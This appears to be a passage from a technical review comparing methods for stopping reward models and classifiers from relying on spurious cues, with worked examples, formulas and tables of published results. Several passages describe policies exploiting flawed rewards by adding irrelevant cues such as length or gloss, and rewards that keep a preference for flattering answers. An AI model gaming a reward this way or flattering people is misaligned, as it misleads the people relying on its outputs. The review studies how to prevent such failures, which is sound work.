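A larger penalty reduced the average reliance on the names and, above λ = 10, also reduced accuracy. At λ = 100, accuracy was 71.6% on unaltered reviews, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training, and 67.1% on reviews with a misleading name, compared with 57.4%. The average also hides a difference between the two names. At λ = 100, the penalty had overcorrected for Adam Sandler's name, so that adding it made positive reviews easier to classify, while the other name still misled the model. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the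 two names have unequal associations in the frozen language model. Because the names overlap with sentiment in the model's representation, a linear layer may be unable to remove the name information without losing some of the sentiment information.

### Varied data without a penalty

Ordinary training may be sufficient if the training data include enough cases where the cue fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues say of their non-linear theorem that environments varied enough to make the penalty safe would also make ordinary training safe.

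Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents did this less often when the researchers had placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, without using an invariance penalty or a partition. The agents learned from the true reward, so the experiment tests the effect of varied data on a policy, not on a reward model.

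CoinRun's true reward is never wrong, so every level with a misplaced coin is clear evidence against running to the end. Human preferences are noisier, so the warehouses need many more exceptions to the colour cue. Suppose a share x of all comparisons use randomly coloured boxes. Colour agrees with the preference in 50% of those and 85% of the rest, so its overall agreement is 0.85 − 0.35x. This falls below the 75% for size only when x exceeds about 29%, and even then ordinary training keeps a weight of about 1.10 on colour. A penalty could use the same comparisons more efficiently if the randomly coloured boxes formed a separate environment, because colour's agreement would then differ by 35 points between environments instead of the original ten.

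Neither varied data nor an invariance penalty helps rule out a cue that predicts people's choices equally well in every environment. In the second digit task of Lin and colleagues, the penalty correctly kept colour because the labels followed colour in both environments. It would also have kept colour if the labels had followed it by mistake. Preference data can contain such mistakes, since annotators tend to favour answers that flatter them. If every group of annotators does this to the same degree, flattery predicts their choices as consistently as helpfulness does, and the penalty leaves flattery in the reward.

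## What does data augmentation rule out, and what does it break?

An invariance penalty can only use variation already in the data. Data augmentation adds variation by making altered copies of examples. The copies' labels depend on someone's claim that the alteration leaves the score unchanged or moves it in a known direction. Augmentation can remove even a cue that predicts people's choices equally well in every environment, as long as someone can alter the cue and nothing else.

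### Recolouring the boxes

In the original box data, a large red box always beats a small blue one. Suppose an engineer asserts that colour is irrelevant, repaints every box red or blue by tossing a coin, and keeps the labels. In a quarter of the new comparisons the large box is red and the small one blue, in another quarter it is the other way round, and in half the colours match. The average loss is

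$$L = -\tfrac12 \log\sigma(w_1) - \tfrac14 \log\sigma(w_1+w_2) - \tfrac14\log\sigma(w_1-w_2)$$

The loss is the same for w₂ and −w₂, where w₂ is the weight on colour, and it curves upwards. So for any weight on size, w₁, the loss is smallest when w₂ = 0. With w₁ = 2, the loss is 0.127 at w₂ = 0, 0.154 at w₂ = 1 and 0.241 at w₂ = 2.

When people's choices are noisy, it matters how the engineer adds the copies. The table uses the pooled warehouse data, where size agrees with the preference in 75% of comparisons and colour in 85%. The best weight on size is 1.10 in every row.

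| Training data | Best weight on colour | Accuracy after colour reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1.73 | 10% |
| Originals, plus a randomly recoloured copy of each | 1.01 | 75% |
| Originals, plus a copy of each with the two colours swapped | 0 | 75% |
| Randomly recoloured copies only | 0 | 75% |

The copies in the second row weaken the colour cue without removing it. Size now outweighs colour, so the reward passes an accuracy test, but a policy trained on it still gains 1.01 by choosing a red box over a blue one of the same size. Swapping the colours, as Peng and colleagues do with unmentioned features, removes the cue because every original then has a counterpart with the same label and the opposite colour difference.

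The engineer could also pair a box with a repainted copy of itself and label the pair a *tie*, meaning neither is better. The loss on a tie is −½[log σ(w₂) + log σ(−w₂)], which is smallest at w₂ = 0. If the original comparisons stay in the training set, ties shrink the weight on colour but never bring it to zero. The same is true of an invariance penalty with a finite λ.

If people instead want red boxes and size merely accompanies their choices, the pooled comparisons can be identical to those above, as Lin and colleagues showed. The same recolouring then produces the same rule based on size alone. If size later agrees with the preference in only 10% of comparisons, that rule is right 10% of the time, whereas a model trained without recolouring would still follow colour and be right 85% of the time. Accuracy on the original comparisons doesn't reveal the error, because recolouring lowers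 it from 85% to 75% whichever feature people care about. Recolouring therefore removes the right cue only if the engineer is correct that colour doesn't matter.

### Altered images in reinforcement learning

Engineers who train agents on images often crop, rotate or recolour the images and assert that the agent should behave as before. The agents in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) learned from the true reward, so the results concern policies and not reward models, but using the transformations relies on the same kind of assertion.

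Such an assertion can be false for mirrored images. If an agent should move left to reach its target, it should move right in the mirrored image. Object recognition rarely has this problem, because a mirrored image of a dog should still be labeled "dog".

Raileanu and colleagues add the assertion to the training objective as two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s)-V(f(s))\big)^2\Big)$$

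Here s is the image, f(s) is the altered image, π is the policy's probabilities for each action, and V is the agent's estimate of its future reward. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalties are zero when the agent acts the same way and expects the same reward on both images. If f mirrors the image and both versions of a scene occur equally often in the game, any policy that makes the first penalty zero moves in the correct direction only half the time.

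The tests of the method used Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with program-generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game and then played new ones. The table gives the average score relative to the ordinary algorithm, which uses no transformations.

| How the transformation is chosen | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 100 | 100 |
| At random from eight | 99.5 | 103.4 |
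| Cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| The best of the eight for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| Automatically, during training | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Choosing a transformation at random loses nearly all of the benefit, so some of the eight must be useless or harmful in some games. Cropping alone achieves most of the gain. The automatic method beats cropping by 7 points, which is about 1.6 standard errors if the published spreads are standard deviations over the ten training runs. So there is stronger evidence that a transformation can be wrong for a task than that each game needs its own.

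The automatic method chooses among the eight transformations during training, favouring those that recently led to high scores and adding a bonus for those it has seldom used. This takes one training run per game, whereas testing each transformation separately takes eight. Engineers still write the list, and the method uses the game's score to choose which invariance to assert. Reward learning has no such score. If the learned reward were used instead, a policy that exploits a correlated cue would also score well, and the method could settle on a transformation that doesn't remove the cue.

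### Reviews rewritten by people

No simple program can reverse the sentiment of a film review while leaving the rest of it alone, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired people to do it. The workers rewrote each review so that the opposite label applied and the text still made sense, without making unnecessary changes. Typical edits replaced adjectives, added sarcasm or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8.

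The label changes here, but a cue stops being predictive for the same reason as with the swapped colours. Suppose horror films mostly get bad reviews in the training data. Rewriting a bad review of a horror film as a good one means each mention of the genre occurs once with each label, so genre no longer predicts the label. Nobody has to name genre as a cue, because the workers decide what matters by what they edit, and whatever they leave in place stops being predictive.

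The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network, a type of LSTM that was already old in 2019, on reviews it had not seen.

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained on the original reviews did barely better than guessing on the rewritten ones, so it must have relied heavily on words that the workers left unchanged. BERT lost much less accuracy on the rewritten reviews, but in language inference it lost more than 30 points on rewritten sentences. The language inference data also contained a clear cue in the second sentence of each pair, since a network that saw only that sentence got 69% of the three-way labels right, although the answer depends on both sentences. After training on both original and rewritten pairs,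 the network that saw only second sentences did little better than chance.

In the second row of the table, a network trained on rewritten reviews does poorly on ordinary ones. This suggests that the rewritten reviews have their own cues, such as the workers' favourite ways of making a sentence negative. High accuracy on other rewritten reviews is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle text from a new source.

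The workers also often edited different parts of a review. Two people rewrote each review, and the positions they changed overlapped by 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. A long review expresses its opinion in many places, and a few edits can be enough to reverse it.

The symmetry that removes a cue also removes an intended feature that nobody edits. Suppose people want boxes that are large and sturdy, and the editors always reverse a preference by swapping the boxes' sizes. Write s for the preferred box's lead in size in the original comparison and b for its lead in sturdiness. The original contributes −log σ(w₁s + w₂b) to the loss. In the edited comparison the other box wins, leading by s in size and trailing by b in sturdiness, which contributes −log σ(w₁s − w₂b). The sum is smallest at w₂ = 0, so the model gives sturdiness no weight.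 Joshi and He argued in 2022 that edits covering few features can leave a model's reliance on other features unchanged or make it worse.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, also criticise minimal edits as too simplistic. They had a language model write looser variants of film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and in some settings training on these worked better than training on the human edits. Looser edits cover more features but make it harder to know which change justified the new label.

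Human edits are expensive. Editing a review took about five minutes and paid $0.65, and the whole study, including the inference data and the checks, cost $10,778. At the same rate, one edit for each of the 60,000 comparisons in a typical preference dataset for chatbots would cost $39,000 and take 5,000 hours.

### Answers rewritten by a language model

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do the editing in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, starts with a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons between chatbot answers and expands it in five steps.

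1. *Finding the attributes.* Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's language model, reads a question with its two answers and lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness. It then lists what would raise or lower each one.
2. *Causal pairs.* For each attribute, Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to improve that attribute alone, and rewrites the preferred answer to make that attribute worse. The better version wins the resulting comparison. This yields ten new pairs per original comparison, and the model also checks whether each rewrite did what the instruction asked.
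3. *Neutral pairs.* The method takes two answers to the same question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so whatever distinguishes them should not matter.
4. *Filtering.* A reward model trained on the original data scores every new pair. Crome keeps only pairs on which this model is unsure or wrong, which leaves a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original.
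5. *Training.* The loss is the ordinary one on the original and causal pairs, plus the tie loss from the box example on the neutral pairs.

Unlike PRISM, Crome needs no list of cues, but it uses Gemini to identify which attributes are relevant. In a published example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the five attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Elsewhere, Srivastava and colleagues name formatting as a typical cue that reward models should ignore. Including format is sensible when the user asks for a table, but it shows that the same feature can be intended for one question and a cue for another. A fixed rule such as "ignore formatting" would not account for this.

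The same example shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. Gemini made the rejected answer longer both when it improved accuracy and when it improved completeness. Its less concise version of the preferred answer passed the check, even though it added a sentence with the opposite explanation of why clearing forests warms the planet, which also made the answer less accurate.

This matters most for response length, because reward models already tend to favour longer answers. Let w₁ be the weight on completeness and w₂ the weight on length. A rewrite that is both more complete and longer contributes −log σ(w₁ + w₂) to the loss, which depends only on the sum of the weights, so adding more such pairs cannot separate them. These pairs may strengthen the link between length and completeness if the model that writes and checks them also tends to mistake length for completeness.

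The neutral pairs are meant to solve this problem, since a longer and a shorter answer to the wrong question should tie. But they constrain the reward only when both answers are irrelevant. Consider a reward of the form

$$r = g \times (w_1 \cdot \text{completeness} + w_2 \cdot \text{length})$$

where g is 1 for an answer that addresses the question and 0 for one that does not. It gives every neutral pair a perfect tie whatever w₂ is, and still favours long answers to the right question. Srivastava and colleagues come close to this point when they explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A large network trained on these pairs may still learn to ignore length in general, because that is one simple way to satisfy the ties, but the labels do not require it.

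Srivastava and colleagues show theoretically that edits to the intended attributes can recover the true reward with only weak dependence on the number of cues, but they assume that changing an intended attribute never changes a cue. Length violates this assumption because changing an intended attribute can also change a response's length. They introduced the neutral pairs because such cues exist.

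The table shows how often reward models ranked a pair of answers correctly on RewardBench. These models score each answer separately with Bradley and Terry's formula. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that makes comparisons out of answers to different questions.

| Base model | Overall: ordinary training | Overall: RRM | Overall: Crome | Hard chat: ordinary training | Hard chat: RRM | Hard chat: Crome |
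|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | 38.3% | 49.3% | 53.6% |

Crome had the best overall score with every base model, and also with a second kind of reward model that reads both answers at once. With that second kind, its lead over RRM reached 5.3 points on Gemma-2 9B. Its gains over RRM were largest on safety questions, at 6.5 to 12.4 points. On the hard chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and reward model.

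reWordBench tests correlated cues more directly by altering the answers in ways that should not change their quality, such as by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description because its makers had not released it. On Gemma-2 9B with both answers as input, ordinary training scored 60.0%, RRM 64.7% and Crome 72.7%. On comparisons from the original source, Crome scored slightly lower than the other two (74.0%, against 74.6% and 75.2%).

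The neutral pairs contributed to this, since every version with ties beat the version with causal pairs alone. Ties based on unrelated questions scored best on RewardBench, but ties made by rewriting did best on reWordBench. To make those, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its original style. Calling the two answers a tie asserts more directly that style is irrelevant, but the label is wrong whenever the rewrite fails to match the content, which the researchers found to be a problem.

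With Gemma-3 27B in place of Gemini as the generator, the method's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that the method matters more than the generator's knowledge, but the halved lead suggests that the generator matters a good deal as well.

They then used the reward models to choose the best of several answers that Gemma-2 9B had written to each harmful prompt in a safety test. With two answers to choose from, the chosen answer complied with the harmful request about 32% of the time under all three reward models. With 32 answers, the rate was 42.1% for ordinary training, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome. The rate rose least with Crome, but its reward model still often gave the highest score to answers people would not want.

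The method replaces human time with computation. It generates ten rewritten answers for each of 60,000 comparisons, or roughly 600,000 in total, and checking them takes more calls to the language model. The filter then discards most of the pairs. The researchers list the amount of computation as a limitation.

### Choosing which ties to add

Crome's filter keeps a tie only if the original reward model gives one of the two answers more than a 70% chance of winning. *Selective Tie Learning* gives a theoretical reason for this kind of rule. Moya and colleagues start with a model already trained on preference comparisons, a pool of candidate ties, and a limit on how many they can add.

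Take length as the cue. Someone notices that a trained model prefers long answers, takes a preferred answer, makes a longer or shorter version with the same content, and labels the two a tie. Let m be the *margin*, the difference in reward that the trained model gives to the two versions. Training on the tie then pushes the weights on the cues with a strength proportional to

$$\tanh(m/2)$$

If the model gives both versions the same reward, the margin m is zero and the model learns nothing from the tie. Ties with large margins also tend to differ in the way that most affects the model's reward. If the differences between tied answers are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as in the preference data, the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 is then expected to reduce reliance about 12 times as much as one with a margin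 of 0.5. The resulting rule is to add the ties with the largest margins, whichever version the model prefers.

The derivation assumes a linear model and a small total weight on the ties. Moya and colleagues also derived a more exact score for each tie, which requires estimating how the rest of the model readjusts. According to this score, some ties increase reliance on the cues. In linear simulations, ranking ties by margin did almost as well as using the more exact score, and 100 ties chosen by margin worked as well as about 300 chosen at random.

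The language model experiments used planted cues, and none of them tested length. In one task, a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, chose between two hotels. A formula based on price, distance and star rating decided which was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, usually looked better for the better hotel too. Each tie paired the winning hotel with a copy whose seven details came from another hotel. In the other task, the safe answer to a risky request always won and usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie paired the safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. Each training set had 5,000 comparisons, and the pool had 2,000 ties. The table shows accuracy after the researchers reversed the cue, averaged over three runs.

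| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the reversed hotels was 30.5%. Selection gave most of the full pool's benefit with a quarter of the ties. Removing the cue left accuracy on hotels from the original source at about 98%, but with the full pool it lowered accuracy on the original emoji data from 96.1% to 92.6%. Selection had the same advantage in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3 4B, although that model's accuracy on hotels reached only about 82% with the full pool.

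Continuing to train the existing model on the ties would take less compute than training a new one, but it worked less well with many ties. With the full pool, continued training reached only 80.2% accuracy on the reversed hotels, against 95.3% for a new model. The average squared margin on a separate set of ties, which measures how strongly the model still responds to the irrelevant details, rose from 27.4 to 32.8 with continued training but fell to 0.5 in the new model. Accuracy alone would have suggested that continued training had reduced the model's reliance on the cue.

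The choice of ties matters only if the ties are true, and in these tasks the researchers knew which ones were because they had defined the reward themselves. Real travellers might care about a hotel's age, and then the same ties would erase a real preference. Treating answers of different lengths as ties carries this risk almost every time, because a version lengthened by repetition is worse to read and a shortened one may leave out something the reader needed. Suppose people prefer the original to a padded version 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. Labelling the pair a tie trains the model to ignore the padding they dislike.

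Moya and colleagues assume the pool of ties already exists and leave open how to build one when nobody has identified the cue. They note that RRM's pairs require no knowledge of the cue, but their theory does not cover such pairs because answers to different questions usually differ in content as well as in the cue.

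## Which cues can each method exclude, and at what cost?

Which method can exclude a cue depends largely on whether a person can name the cue and whether the strength of its link to people's choices varies between the available environments. These two properties give four cases. Two harder cases arise when a cue is partly relevant to what people want, and when nobody can change the cue without also changing the intended feature. In the table, "by design" marks a verdict that follows from how the method works, and "in tests" marks one that rests on experiments.

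| Cue | Example | Human feature feedback | Invariance penalty | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nameable, strength varies | Red boxes, which agree with the preference in 80% of comparisons at one warehouse and 90% at the other | Yes (by design for listed features, in tests for free text) | Yes (by design) | Yes (by design) |
| Nameable, strength constant | A stock opening phrase that every annotator group favours equally | Yes for listed features, no for free text (by design) | No (by design) | Yes (by design) |
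| Not nameable, strength varies | An unnoticed watermark on photographs | Only if people can list what matters (by design) | Sometimes (in tests) | Only if people edit the intended feature instead (by design) |
| Not nameable, strength constant | The spinning arm in Reacher | Only if people can list what matters (in tests) | No (by design) | Only if people edit the intended feature instead (by design) |
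| Partly relevant | The length of a chatbot's answer | Partly (in tests) | No (by design) | Only with extra knowledge (by design) |
| Entangled with the intended feature | Length and completeness | No (in tests) | No (by design) | No (by design) |

All three methods can exclude the red boxes, but the penalty works only if the model cannot recognise the environment from the input. If the photographs show the floor of each warehouse, a network can give colour its best weight at each site, 1.39 at the first and 2.20 at the second. Rescaling the scores would then not lower the loss at either site, so the penalty is zero and colour stays in the reward. Real inputs can carry such information. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on markers in chest X-rays that differed between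 hospitals.

If every group of annotators favours a stock opening phrase equally, an engineer can still delete the phrase and keep the label. An invariance penalty can't exclude the phrase, because *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) notes that invariance methods assume the mix of groups shifts between environments. Free-text reasons have a similar weakness. In ReCouPLe, the word "larger" was tied to actual size only because colour varied between tasks. A list of features with separate values avoids this problem because the learner can swap the phrase while holding everything else fixed.

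Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the watermark in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Many photographs of cartons in the training set had Chinese text across the middle, but none in the validation set did. In principle, a penalty can use such a difference even if nobody has named the cue, but penalties have worked more reliably on planted cues than on natural ones. People can also exclude the watermark without noticing it if they mark the carton and the learner ignores the rest of the picture, or if they replace the carton with another object and leave the watermark in place.

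The Reacher recordings came from a single source, so an invariance penalty has no environments to compare. Removing the irrelevant inputs helped greatly, and a complete list of relevant features would do the same. An engineer could also move the target in a recording without changing the arm's motion, which would change the reward but not the spin. Listing features and editing recordings both require people to know the intended feature, and both discard anything relevant that people forget.

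Answer length is harder because the right weight is not zero. Suppose people's real preference for longer answers justifies a weight of 0.5, and a habit of picking the longer text adds 0.3 in one group of annotators and 0.9 in another. The weights that best fit the two groups are then 0.8 and 1.4, and a strong invariance penalty pushes the weight towards zero instead of 0.5. If the habit adds 0.6 in both groups, the penalty leaves the weight at 1.1. Ties between long and short versions also push the weight to zero, unless someone knows which additions are padding. A stated reason can apply to a single comparison, so length can count in one answer and not in another. The best evidence is that the variant of ReCouPLe that let other features count did better when the reward had several components.

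Completeness and length may always vary together in the data, since adding a missing fact makes an answer longer. A penalty then keeps both or drops both, and a rewrite changes both. Feedback that completeness matters does not separate them either, just as feature traces did not separate distance from the angle of the robot's elbow. When the methods tested in *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) failed to suppress a cue, the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions approached 1. The remedy is to collect new outcomes, such as short complete answers and long empty ones.

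### Several cues at once

These verdicts treat one cue at a time, but real data contain several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test how suppressing one cue affects the others. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley for a sedan or a forest road for a truck) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant for a sedan or a cow for a truck). The two cues are independent given the type of car, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of pictures.

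The table shows accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training data, then how many points accuracy changes when one or both cues are misleading. Group DRO trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It relies on a similar partition, using labels for which cue each picture contains, but has no invariance penalty. EIIL infers the partition from an ordinary model trained for one or two passes through the data.

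| Method | Accuracy, usual proportions | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix (general augmentation) | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F (augmentation aimed at the cues) | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
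| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With labels for one cue, Group DRO nearly removed that cue's effect but more than doubled the damage from the other. The largest increase came from a method that discards pictures until all groups are the same size. With only object labels, it increased the loss from a misleading background from 15.4 points to 60.2. Using labels for both cues avoided this but lowered accuracy on pictures with the cues in their usual proportions by 6 points for Group DRO and by up to 26 for the other methods.

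Inferring the labels did not help, because the network learned the cues at different times. After one pass, its answers matched the background in 83% of pictures and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL therefore suppressed the background when it started from the model after one pass, and the object when it started from the model after two. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a measure of how easily a network learns a feature similarly missed a cue that the network learned after another.

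General augmentation can also increase a network's reliance on correlated cues. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, tripled the loss from a misleading background. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that adding random noise to coloured digits made a network rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label.

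The best method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image. It also trains a classifier that estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The method needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to name both cues and be able to alter them.

### Why removing one cue can hurt

Li and colleagues describe these results as greater reliance on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives another explanation. Adding a third feature to the box example illustrates it. Suppose size agrees with the preference in 75% of comparisons, colour in 85% and gloss in 80%, independently of each other. The best weights are then 1.10, 1.73 and 1.39. The table gives the larger box's lead in score over a small box with the opposite colour and finish. A negative lead means the model picks the wrong box.

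| Larger box | No cue removed | Gloss removed | Colour removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and glossy | 4.22 | 2.83 | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Blue and glossy | 0.76 | −0.63 | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Red and matt | 1.44 | 2.83 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| Blue and matt | −2.02 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 1.10 |

Removing gloss makes the model reject the large blue glossy box, because gloss had been compensating for the misleading colour, whose weight is still 1.73. The lowest lead in each column still rises as more cues are removed. More generally, Alavi proves that in his linear model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as a method covers more cues, though accuracy on individual groups can.

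This explanation fits UrbanCars well. When the discarding method used only object labels, accuracy fell by 60.2 points with a misleading background and by 62.4 with both cues misleading, so the object hardly mattered any more. Accuracy on pictures with both cues misleading rose slightly, from 28.8% to 30.7%. Most of the apparent increase in reliance on the background may therefore come from removing a second cue that had hidden that reliance. A larger accuracy gap alone doesn't show that a method has made a model worse overall.

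So a method also doesn't have to remove every cue. If gloss agreed with the preference in only 60% of comparisons, its weight would be 0.41, and removing colour alone would leave the larger box ahead by at least 0.69. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* proposes a way to find a small set of cues that is sufficient to remove, when the training data have extra labels and some of those labels describe possible cues. Removing only such a set guarantees less for a reward model than for a classifier, because a policy trained to get high scores could still raise its score by adding gloss.

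Errors in the altered copies limit how many cues a method can safely leave in place. Suppose a fraction δ of the copies accidentally reverse the size difference but keep the old label. If size agrees with the preference with probability p and the remaining cues have a total weight R, size still outweighs them as long as

$$\delta < \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

With p = 0.75, the limit is 50% if no cues are left. If gloss remains, the limit falls to 30% when gloss agrees in 60% of comparisons and to 10% when it agrees in 70%.

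Alavi tested both results on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Removing the influence of the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the influence of both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. With only the background's influence removed, letting 5% of the copies show the wrong kind of bird cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although the theory had predicted a tolerance of 10%. After this failure, Alavi corrected the formula for the small share of waterbirds in the data, which lowered the predicted tolerance to 3%.

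### Watermarks in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also built ImageNet-W, which adds a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The watermark lowered the accuracy of all 19 models they tested, by 10.7 points on average. For ResNet-50, a standard network, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. On carton images, however, the watermark raised accuracy by 26.7 points on average. Some of the models were pretrained on billions of web images, but this did not solve the problem, partly because carton photographs in those collections also had watermarks.

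Targeted augmentation reduced reliance on the cue it altered. Adding watermarks at random in training reduced the loss from 25.4 points to 5.8. Changing the texture of training images reduced reliance on texture but raised the advantage a watermark gives real cartons from 30 points to 36. Li and colleagues count this as amplification, but ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so the difference is three photographs. Their ImageNet results show that reducing reliance on one cue leaves reliance on the others in place, but they are much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results that it increases reliance on the others. Last Layer Ensemble reduced reliance on watermarks, texture and background together, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images (76.25% against 76.39%).

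### Comparisons on the same data

Alavi ran an invariance penalty and data augmentation on five image tasks with the same base network. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a person is blond, and the cue is gender. In Spawrious, the cue is the location, which is tied to one class in the "one-to-one" version and shared between classes in the other. The table shows accuracy on the worst group. *Exact edits* swap the true background or object, which is possible only when the images are composites. *Generated edits* come from an image model, and other models propose what to change by comparing the classifier's mistakes with its confident correct predictions.

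| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Invariance penalty | 77.1% | 66.7% | 34.3% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not possible | not possible | not possible |
| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

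Exact edits did best wherever they were possible. Even with group labels, the penalty clearly beat ordinary training only on UrbanCars. Generated edits were far less effective than exact ones because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits on composited pictures changed the background type. On CelebA, an example of the entangled case, they did not help at all because the image model could not reliably change a person's gender without changing the hair.

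The comparison has limits. Alavi is the only author, he used AI assistants for much of the theory, code and experiments, and he did not tune any of the baselines. The penalty might have done better with tuning.

Delzer and Bender compared feedback from a teacher with methods that need group labels, using deliberately hard tasks. Most tasks had 800 training images, and the cue was misleading in as few as eight of them. In *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, a generator alters an image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The teacher never names the cue, and the method can work even when the cue agrees with every training label, which is the hardest of the four basic cases.

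The feedback method had the highest accuracy, averaged over groups, in six of nine settings. When the task was to recognise smiles and the cue was a watermark's opacity, it raised this average from 51.3% to 79.6%, compared with 56.3% for Group DRO. On one version of a medical image task, it gave no improvement, while Group DRO gained 5.6 points. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, not a person, so these results show what accurate feedback can achieve but not how often people would give it.

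No study appears to compare all three methods on one reward-learning task. The closest is the mushroom experiment by Peng and colleagues, where combining questions about features with swapped comparisons worked better than using either alone. Scores from separate studies of chatbot reward models are not directly comparable because the studies use different base models and training data. The image results probably overstate what augmentation can do for chatbots, since exact edits are easy in composited pictures but rare in text.

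### Costs

The figures below come from the experiments and worked examples in earlier sections, so they show the size of each cost on particular tasks.

| Cost | Human feature feedback | Invariance penalty | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Ten traces per feature, hundreds of similarity answers, or a reason for as few as a quarter of the labels | None per example, if someone has recorded the environments | Little for recolouring; about five minutes per review rewritten by hand |
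| Environments to collect | None with listed features; free-text reasons need tasks in which the cue differs | More than the number of cues, for linear models | None |
| Data to generate | None, or up to 31 swapped comparisons per answer about mushrooms | None | One copy per comparison for a colour swap; about 600,000 rewritten answers for 60,000 comparisons in Crome |
| Tuning | The weight of the feedback in the loss | λ, which had to exceed 62 in one box example and 1,550 in another | Which changes to make and which copies to keep |
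| Accuracy given up on the original data | 0.1 to 1.4 points on film reviews, up to 11 on language inference | 2 to 12 points on text with planted cues, 17 on coloured digits | 0.6 points for Crome, 3.5 for ties about emojis |

The values in the last row depend more on the cue than on the method. In the warehouse data, any method that removes colour completely loses ten points of accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, between reliance on a cue and error on data from the original source. Small losses in the table may therefore mean that the cue was weak or that the method removed only part of it.

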